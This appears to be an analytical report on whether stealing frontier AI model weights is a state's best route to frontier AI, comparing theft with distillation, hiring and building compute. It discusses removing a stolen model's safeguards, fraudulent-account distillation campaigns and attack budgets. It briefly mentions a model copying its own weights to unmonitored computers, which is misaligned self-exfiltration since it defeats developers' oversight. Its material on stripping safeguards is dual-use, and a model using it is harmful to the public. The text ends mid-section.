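# Whether Stealing Model Weights Is a State's Best Route to Frontier AI

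## What does the claim say, and what does a state need to have frontier AI?

A frontier model is an AI model whose capabilities are at or near the best available at the time. A handful of companies build such models. Most are American, and Chinese developers are the closest behind. Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that its developer adjusts during training and saves as a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without the developer's help. Governments, companies and security researchers therefore treat the theft of weights as a danger in its own right.

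A common argument about that danger has four steps:

1. Frontier AI is worth an enormous amount to a state.
2. The weights carry that worth.
3. A determined state would therefore pay any price for the weights.
4. So no defence will hold.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known statement of the "any price" step in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his book-length manuscript of June 2024. He predicted that AI would become the top priority of every intelligence agency, and that the agencies would then "employ extraordinary means and pay any cost to infiltrate the AI labs". He expected this effort in the near future, once governments had grasped what AI could do. He thought the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time, would do little for China without the recipe behind them. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National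 Security*, objected that the forecast of such an early arrival rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said he assumed that China was already "getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code", though research and code are different from weights.

Few people in the debate deny that frontier AI is very valuable. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) says both the American and Chinese governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) predicts that AI will soon be strong enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and that a regime with a new capability in targeting or in finding software flaws could field it within weeks. Anthropic has an interest in this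 argument because it develops and sells the Claude models and wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. There is less agreement about how much it is worth to have the newest models rather than ones a few months old. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Select Committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want to put AI to use and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. A government with that goal has less reason to spend heavily on getting the very best model than one that expects a decisive military advantage from it.

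The argument that a model's value lies in its weights is mostly about cost. RAND, the American research institute, calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work because producing them takes large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though both figures are now old. A thief avoids these costs, as well as the talent and infrastructure costs that the estimates exclude, and pays only to run the model.

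Many of those who fear theft most do not conclude that no defence will hold. Aschenbrenner warns against fatalism. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, expected that states had already stolen weights and other crucial secrets, and put most labs between the second and third of RAND's five grades of protection, yet he called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, conclude from interviews and a workshop with experts that no single company can handle state threats alone, which is an argument for government help. The policy researcher Miles Brundage half-jokingly calls those who do give up "security doomers". In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he defines them as people who think that AI companies cannot keep their systems from sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only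 by slowing research too much.

Brundage replies that nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on San Francisco, in part because good security has made building a bomb more cost-effective than stealing one. A bomb is enormously valuable, but a state wouldn't pay an unlimited price to steal one, because it could build one instead. Likewise, even if a model's value lies in its weights, it doesn't follow that a state would pay any price for them, so that step in the argument needs testing. The price a state would pay for stolen weights depends on their marginal value, meaning what a stolen model adds beyond what the state could get by its next-best route. Comparing the routes requires knowing what goes into a model.

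### How developers make a frontier model

A model starts as a network whose weights are random numbers. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each token from the ones before. The training program measures the error of each prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The error is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the error from about 2.3 to about 1.6. Over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips running for weeks or months, these small adjustments give the network a broad command of language, facts and patterns of reasoning.

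At this point, a model continues text well but follows instructions badly. *Supervised fine-tuning* addresses this by training the model in the same way on far less text, made up of example tasks with good answers. People or a stronger model can write the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer trains the model on its own attempts. The model tries each problem many times and a grader scores the results. The grader may be a program that tests the code the model wrote, an answer key for a mathematics problem, or a second model that has learned what people prefer. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This stage is expensive because the chips have to run the model to produce all those attempts before they can adjust it. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement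 learning. Brundage describes R1, the model that made the Chinese developer DeepSeek famous in early 2025, as using an approach similar to one that OpenAI had demonstrated a few months before, in which reinforcement learning draws out longer and more useful chains of reasoning before the answer.

In *deployment*, the developer loads the finished weights onto chips and runs them to answer users, a process called inference. Customers receive answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The deployed system also includes ordinary software, such as an interface, search and coding tools, filters, and methods that let the model work longer on a hard question. Every answer uses compute, and Brundage says that most computing hardware is used to run models, not train them.

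### The four inputs

Frontier AI requires four inputs. *Compute* is the chips and the power to run them, which developers need for training, for the many experiments before a large training run, and for inference. *Data* covers the text for pre-training, the example answers for fine-tuning, and the problems and graders for reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic insights* are the methods and design knowledge that let a developer get a better model from the same compute. *People* are needed who know how to combine the other three. Much of what they know is not written down, such as how to tell early that a large run is going wrong, or which of many settings is causing the problem.

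Anthropic ranks compute above the other inputs, holding that talent, data and algorithms are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Aschenbrenner estimates that stealing the leading labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because algorithmic insights multiply compute. If a better method gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power, a developer with 100,000 chips can train as if it had a million, but one with 100 chips can train only as if it had 1,000, which is still far from the frontier. So an insight is worth most to a state that already has many chips, and very little to one that has almost none. Anthropic adds that discovering insights also takes compute, since more chips allow more experiments.

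### What a state might want from a model

States could want frontier AI for different reasons, and the reason decides which inputs they need.

A state may want to *use* a strong model now, for example to find flaws in foreign software or to speed up weapons research. It may want to be able to *make* the next one, so that it does not depend on others' releases. Or it may want to *deny* a rival its lead, by catching up or by slowing the rival down. Profit is a less likely motive. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee points out that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale. He makes an exception for a model that was not on public sale before the theft.

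Suppose a state steals the weights of a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. If it has enough chips for inference, its hackers can use the model within days, without filters or account checks, so the theft serves the first aim very well. It does much less for the second. A year later, the developer has released two better models, while the state still has the old one and lacks the training data, code and team to build a successor. The theft hasn't slowed the developer at all, because the developer still has its own copy of the weights. If the state had instead hired three of the developer's senior researchers, its hackers would have no new tool that month, but its own laboratories might train a much better model the following year, and the developer would be three people short.

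Nevo similarly distinguishes long-run competition among countries, where a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear, from misuse, where it hardly matters that the company has a better model a few months later. He adds that even in long-run competition, theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

A state could eventually use a stolen model both directly and to build the next one. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research itself, because the thief could immediately use it to develop its successor, even after starting far behind. How soon that could happen greatly affects what stolen weights are worth, since AI systems already do a growing share of AI research.

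Slowing a rival down is a separate goal from obtaining frontier AI. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, says a country can catch up in a technology race by innovating faster or by making its adversary innovate more slowly. His examples of the second are corrupting a rival's training data, deleting its saved work and taking its data centres offline. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, argues that sabotage would stay attractive even after China had drawn level, because once AI does much of the work of AI research, a developer that loses days or weeks at the wrong moment might never make up the time. A state that believes this has a reason to break into a rival's laboratory even if it has no use for the weights.

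### Six routes

The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) found that China was lawfully buying large volumes of advanced chips, smuggling others, and fraudulently extracting capabilities from American developers at the same time. States can combine routes to frontier AI. There are six broad routes, and they supply different things.

| Route | What the state gets | Inputs it supplies |
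|---|---|---|
| Stealing a rival's weights | One finished model | None of the four directly; the product of all of them |
| Training on a rival model's answers | Example answers and worked solutions | Data |
| Copying a rival's methods | Published or stolen designs, code and know-how | Algorithmic insights |
| Hiring a rival's researchers | Experienced staff | People, and the insights they carry |
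| Building its own computing power | Chips, data centres and electricity, or rented access to them | Compute |
| Downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its weights | One finished model | None of the four directly; the product of its developer's inputs |

Training on the answers of a rival's model mainly supplies data, but data of that quality also reduces the need for other inputs. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek of using this practice to generate synthetic training data and so cut its compute and research costs. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge as an attack on China's progress in AI, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*.

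### Who acts for the state

"The state" can mean several kinds of actor, including an intelligence service. Mahmood describes how Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, spent about five years recruiting people inside American and French aviation companies to obtain engine designs and other trade secrets. A federal jury convicted him in 2021. The state can also be a ministry or state fund that steals nothing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the Select Committee on China, says leading Chinese developers run heavy losses, which state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help them bear. A third kind of actor is a private company whose conduct the government knows about and tolerates. The American agencies say only that the distillation campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing ordered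 them.

These actors differ in what they want and what they could lose from a theft. A company that trains on a rival model's answers spends its own money, risks losing access or being sanctioned, and wants a product it can sell. An intelligence service has people who can break into networks, but it usually has neither the chips nor the engineers to train a frontier model. Stolen weights can help its own operations straight away, but to help the country build the next model, it has to pass them to a developer that can learn from them. Mahmood thinks that nationalising China's AI companies would tie developers to the intelligence services and let researchers tell the services which secrets to target.

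## What would stolen weights give a state, and at what cost?

To use a model's stolen weights, an intelligence service also needs chips for inference and the model's architecture, according to RAND (2024). The architecture is the plan of the network, which shows how the weights are used in its calculations. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many employees work with it. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weight file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, describes a stolen frontier model as something an adversary can deploy at once, without further research of its own.

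### What a thief can do with the copy

The simplest use of stolen weights is to run the model in private. When a government uses a commercial AI service, the provider can log its questions, notice patterns and close the account. A state that runs the model on its own chips can ask about a rival's software or weapons without the developer seeing the questions or being able to cut off access. For an intelligence service, that secrecy may matter as much as the quality of the answers.

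The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they aren't stolen with the weights. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, but a thief can undo that with further training, and the developer can't stop it. Banerjee expects thieves to produce a "helpful-only" version and use it for mass surveillance, weapons development or bioterrorism.

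Having the weights also lets a state adapt the model to its own purposes. It could fine-tune the model on intercepted messages, on military documents in its own language, or on the code that runs its rivals' older industrial equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that training after the expensive pre-training stage can greatly improve a model's capabilities at low cost, so a state that could never have afforded pre-training could afford this later training.

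Stolen weights are also better than any paid service for training another model. At every step, a model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and then picks one. A paying customer sees the chosen token and at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates. Many providers also hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the answer, or show only a summary. Someone with the weights can see the whole trace and every probability.

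To see why the probabilities help, suppose the teacher gives "bridge" a probability of 0.6 as the next word, "tunnel" 0.3 and "ferry" 0.1. A student model that learns from the teacher's text sees only one of these words, and its training pushes up the probability of that word. A student that learns from the full list can instead minimise

−(0.6 ln *b* + 0.3 ln *t* + 0.1 ln *f*),

where *b*, *t* and *f* are the probabilities the student gives the three words. This error is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Learning from text leads to the same place on average, but with much more noise. Estimating the 0.3 from picks alone, with a standard error of 0.03, takes about 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03², or 233, picks at the same point in the same text. The weights give the exact number in one pass. In practice the saving is smaller than 233-fold, because a student also learns from similar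 passages elsewhere.

A state that has stolen a model may still have reasons to use it as a teacher for a smaller student model. The student is cheaper to run, and a national developer may want to build the stolen model's skills into a line of models it understands and can keep improving. Using a student also makes the theft harder to detect. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and recognise a stolen copy by how it reacted to the phrase.

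### What the file leaves out

Weights contain the result of training but only traces of how the developer produced it. They don't include the training data, which is a moderate loss for pre-training. RAND notes that developers often scrape this text from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and a state can do the same. The problems and graders for reinforcement learning are harder to replace. The stolen model can write example answers, but somebody has to devise tasks difficult enough to teach it something new.

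Stolen weights also come without the training code, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that a complete custom training system can run to tens of thousands of lines. The state would also lack the developer's record of everything it tried, including what failed. Some of that record comes from models that outsiders never see. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" it doesn't intend to release. A state that steals one released model doesn't learn how the others turned out, so it may spend months and a lot of compute repeating the developer's mistakes. It also doesn't get later versions, so it must steal again or train its own successor.

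People disagree about how much of the method a thief could recover from the weights. Banerjee thinks they reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents or the model kept learning while in use. In those cases, a thief might get trade secrets by asking the model for them. A reader who commented on his post doubted that today's models contain such secrets, or that a thief could extract them if they did, but thought a thief might infer some of the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. None of the three offers a measurement. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets as well, so theft of the weights alone may be unusual.

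### Which motives hold up

Banerjee's post lists seven reasons to steal weights, several of which he doubts. One reader complained that the first two, selling access to the model and learning how to build better ones, looked like reasons *not* to steal. Banerjee adds that even a thief selling a model nobody else offers would soon lose the market, because the developer could release its best model and undercut the thief.

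Another possible motive is reselling the stolen weights to another government. Banerjee supposes some states might pay $100 million or more, though he assumes only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence would buy. He doubts the price would hold if free open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. His doubts about profit and research insight also apply to the buyer.

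Two kinds of weight theft have little to do with states. An activist might steal a model to make it available to everyone, or a model might copy its own weights to computers its developer doesn't monitor. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, because it would suffer diplomatically if the theft became known.

That leaves two motives that fit a state well. It may want to use the model without safeguards, or to get a model the developer hasn't yet released. Banerjee considers an unreleased model most valuable when it speeds up AI research. Almost any state with the weights and enough chips can use the model without safeguards.

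### How many chips the model needs

DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models anyone can download, published unusually detailed figures for one day of service in late February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. The two models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens on an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips (226.75 servers of eight). Each chip therefore generated about 93 million tokens a day, or 1,072 a second. Users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, as Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) also reports, so each chip served about 50 users at once.

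These figures are favourable. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* tests the same model on a somewhat better chip, the H200, with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens and 50 tokens a second for each user. Under these conditions, an H200 handles 982 tokens a second. Only a ninth of those, about 109 a second, are output, which is enough for two users per chip.

Much of the difference comes from how many requests a chip processes together. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes the trade-off: processing more requests at once produces more tokens overall, but each user waits longer. DeepSeek also had less input to process per output token, and reused stored work for more than half of that input. The two rates are reasonable low and high estimates for this model.

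The table compares three possible users. The first is a hacking unit with 100 agents, copies of the model that work through long tasks on their own, running day and night. The second is a ministry whose 50,000 officials each use 20,000 output tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 15,000 words, most of which would be reasoning that nobody reads. The third is a research workforce of about 30,000 agents running at a time, the size Anthropic reported in September 2026. The table assumes that each agent writes 21 tokens a second at DeepSeek's rate and 50 at the H200 rate, and that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the price DeepSeek used for its own accounts.

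| User | Chips at DeepSeek's rate | Chips at the H200 test's rate | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking unit, 100 agents | 16 | 46 | $0.3 million to $0.8 million |
| Ministry, 50,000 officials | 32 | 320 | $0.6 million to $5.6 million |
| Research workforce, 30,000 agents | 590 | 13,750 | $10 million to $240 million |

The hacking unit needs two eight-chip servers to hold the model, although two chips would be fast enough at DeepSeek's rate. The model's 671 billion weights fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and a server with eight 80-gigabyte H800s holds only 640.

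A stolen frontier model would probably cost more to run than DeepSeek's, because it may be several times larger. Agents also keep more text in memory than chatbots do. DeepSeek's service held an average of 4,989 tokens in memory while generating each token of output. An agent that has worked for hours may hold twenty times that, so each chip can run fewer agents.

One real project suggests how high the cost could go. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked a combined 800 hours on an AI safety research problem and used about $18,000 of compute. That is $22.50 per agent-hour, the price of renting eleven chips. At that rate, 30,000 agents would need almost 340,000 chips and cost about $5.9 billion a year. The rate probably overstates what a thief would pay for inference alone, because it may include the agents' experiments and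 a commercial price for the model. Even at that rate, the hacking unit would cost only about $20 million a year.

Older chips are at the greatest disadvantage when users want quick answers. In the same test at 50 tokens a second for each user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* measured 74 tokens a second for each H100, while SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* measured 1,779 for the newer B300. The hacking unit would need about 600 of the older chips or 25 of the newer ones. When speed for each user doesn't matter, an H100 reaches 1,376 tokens a second and an H200 reaches 2,965, so the H200's lead over the H100 shrinks from thirteenfold to about twofold. A state with old chips could therefore use the model well for work that can wait overnight, such as searching a large body of code for flaws.

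A state wouldn't need the developer's serving software either. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), the team behind SGLang, a free program for running models, reports matching DeepSeek's performance on 96 rented H100 chips. vLLM, another free program, has since sustained 2,200 tokens a second per H200 chip on DeepSeek's models. Engineers would need some time to support an unfamiliar architecture, but many countries have people who can do that work.

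Using the stolen model to generate training data for another model is also cheap. A million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, which one chip would take 108 days to generate at DeepSeek's rate. A hundred chips could finish in just over a day, for about $5,000 in rent. If the stolen model cost ten times as much to run, the rent would be about $50,000. Training a strong model on those solutions takes more compute than generating them.

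A state with a few hundred advanced chips could equip its hackers and build a large set of teaching material, and with a few thousand it could probably serve a ministry too. Even then, it could not run the research workforce, because the agents need chips for their experiments as well as for inference. The states with the most compute are therefore best placed to turn stolen weights into a lasting research effort, but they also have the best chance of building a strong model themselves.

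### What the theft costs

RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse both scales. The effort shown in the table is roughly the maximum for each grade.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
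| OC1 | 1 | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | 10 | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

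The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. None of RAND's security levels guarantees that a theft will fail, and RAND describes the higher levels more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

RAND chose the sums to sort attackers into grades, and they don't record what any theft has cost. RAND's experts also agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about weaker attackers, so the scale is least certain for the grades that matter most for states.

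For a state with a large intelligence service, the extra cost of one more operation may be far below the figures in the table. RAND notes that states in general have already paid for the people, tools and access, and can use them many times. A billion dollars is still a lot of money for espionage. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on them. A full OC5 operation could cost more than North Korea's annual spending, although the state would spread the cost over several years.

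China might find the people harder to spare than the money. RAND cites a remark by then FBI director Christopher Wray implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. An OC5 operation would take fewer than 1 in 100 of them, but it needs specialists whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. While those specialists spend years on one AI company, they can't work on military networks, foreign ministries or dissidents abroad, so the state gives up the intelligence they would have gathered there.

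Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put total server spending by DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, at around $1.6 billion. The most expensive theft on RAND's scale would cost more than half that amount. If it succeeded, the theft would give the state a frontier model, which buying servers alone would not. But the state could reuse the servers for every model it trained afterwards, while the stolen model would become outdated.

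A theft can also fail, which raises the average cost of a successful one. Suppose an OC4 operation costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of getting the weights. Twenty such operations would cost $200 million, and if their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chances are not independent, though, because a company that catches one attempt will tighten its defences. Banerjee raises the possibility that attackers get only "one chance" for this reason, although he wouldn't be surprised if they got many. RAND notes that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent than copying a short document.

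### How well the leading companies defend their weights

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the claim, and neither company immediately replied to its questions.

Brianna Rosen told the Financial Times that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen is a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security practices. Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it didn't believe any leading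 developer had reached the level required. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, and that companies and governments needed to work together on the problem.

The grade is plausible despite the anonymous sources. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the frontier companies at about SL3, and Ladish's estimate for most labs in 2024 was a little lower. Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. But a security level is a judgement about defences as a whole, and a company can miss some of RAND's benchmarks and still be hard to steal from. We also can't tell from the grade whether a state has already taken the weights.

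If the report is right, a state may not need anything close to a top-priority operation to steal weights now. SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, and the next grade of attacker has a budget of at most $10 million. At $10 million, theft would cost much less than the $100 million or more that Banerjee thinks some governments might pay for the file, and far less than training a frontier model. States may also have a growing incentive to steal. Gupta reports that, according to US officials, the two companies had developed software able to break some encryption standards, and an intelligence service would want a model with that skill. The US National Security Agency called the companies' discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, though its joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

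The report doesn't show how much a state would be willing to pay for weights. A state that takes them from a company at SL3 shows only that they were worth the small cost of taking them. Evidence that a state would pay "any price" would have to come from one that spent at least as much as an OC5 operation costs while it had cheaper ways to get a comparable model.

Better defences would force states to make that choice. A company that moved from SL3 to SL5 would raise the effort a thief needs from the level of OC4, with budgets up to $10 million, to the limits of OC5 or beyond, around a hundred times as much. Rosen told the Financial Times that the company would also have to isolate systems from outside networks, control its suppliers more tightly and limit what employees can reach, all of which could slow its research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for an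 SL5 site that only runs finished models, and even its operators would have to accept limited connections and fixed software.

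## How close can a state get by training on a rival model's answers?

A company can cut its weights off from the internet, but it still has to send answers to its customers. Anyone who collects enough of those answers can train their own model on them, a practice known as distillation. The term originally meant training a "student" model to match every probability the "teacher" model calculates. Customers don't get all of those probabilities, so Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" describes the current practice better.

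Most distillation is legitimate. Developers train small, cheap models on the outputs of their own large ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do the same. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "adversarial" only for extraction at scale, through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary's developers.

### Four uses of a stronger model

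CNAS distinguishes four ways to use the stronger model at different points in training. Suppose a developer wants its weaker model to convert old banking software into a modern programming language.

The developer could ask the stronger model to invent thousands of small banking programs and convert each one. The programs and their conversions are *synthetic data*. The developer can add the conversions to the ordinary text used in pre-training, or use them as example answers in supervised fine-tuning. The tasks are useful even without the answers, because reinforcement learning needs many problems for the student to attempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the labs the company caught wanted either answers to train on or tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

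The developer could also collect the teacher's *reasoning traces*, which would show how it worked out the dependencies between parts of a program, what it tried first and where it noticed a mistake. The student learns to write out its reasoning before the answer. This training mostly happens in supervised fine-tuning, or in "mid-training", a stage just before it in which developers train on a large amount of carefully chosen text.

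A developer can use the stronger model for *data cleaning*. If the developer has a million old programs from public sources, many will be broken or duplicated, and the stronger model can pick out the ones worth keeping for pre-training or fine-tuning. Lambert thinks most distillation is this kind of processing, in which a developer uses many tokens to get a few good ones.

The last use is *grading*, in which the teacher scores the student's work during reinforcement learning. An ordinary program can check whether the converted software calculates the same account balances, but it can't easily judge whether the conversion kept every feature of a large system, whereas a strong model can. The student learns from the teacher's scores and doesn't train on the teacher's text.

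### What reasoning traces changed

Early attempts at distillation were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to write in ChatGPT's confident, tidy style, and human raters judged their answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily.

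Reasoning traces give the student more to learn from than answers alone. If the question is 17 × 24, a student that sees only the answer, 408, has to learn to produce it in one step, while one that sees "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" can learn three easy steps that also work for other numbers. A trace for a hard problem also includes failed attempts and checks, so the student can learn when to check its work and change approach. The student still has to be able to do each step, and that ability comes largely from its own pre-training.

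Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning traces because it feared distillation. He says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without traces would be very hard to train on. Hiding traces therefore makes distillation harder, but it doesn't prevent it entirely. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all recovered at least some of Claude's reasoning.

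### The campaigns that companies have disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. Google also reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts, which CNAS estimates at 1 billion to 2.5 billion tokens. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation.

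In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba was over 151 million, and its counts for five companies totaled about 190 million. The daily averages below are each September count divided by the length of its period.

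| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February report | Exchanges in Anthropic's September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
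| Xiaomi | None reported | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | | |

The counts include some exchanges that did not become training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean data it had already collected. But the counts leave out exchanges Anthropic did not detect and transcripts that companies bought from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

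Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so 190 million exchanges would be about 2 trillion to 5 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion, so even a small fraction of those exchanges would be plenty. Volume doesn't limit these companies, and beyond a certain point another million exchanges probably adds little.

The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but outsiders can't check that. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that China's Commerce Ministry says the accusations have no factual or legal basis, and that Moonshot declined to comment. It would be surprising if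 Anthropic had invented campaigns on this scale, especially as OpenAI and Google describe similar ones, but it is much less certain what the campaigns achieved.

### What the American agencies claim

The strongest claim about the effect of training on a rival's answers comes from the American government. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. They said it made development much faster and cheaper, but not by how much. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

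Their evidence includes a list of twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But at least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so the dates don't fit those original releases. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. The two Gemini 2.5 previews appeared in the spring, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, after the alleged campaign had supposedly ended.

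The most likely explanation is that the agencies use "R1" and "V3" for whole families, since DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025. They seem to do the same with MiniMax's M2. They list Gemini 3 Pro among its teachers, but M2 first came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. MiniMax released new versions of M2 after that.

If so, the list is weak evidence about the original R1. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly predate it, and neither is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, whose hidden reasoning OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of taking, isn't on the list. Moonshot's list even includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The campaigns may still have happened, but the agencies have been careless about what they link to what.

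### How much ability crosses over

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tries to measure how much distillation helps. Its clearest data come from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. In the table, AIME is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. "Active" weights are those a model uses for any one token, which for R1 is 37 billion of its 671 billion.

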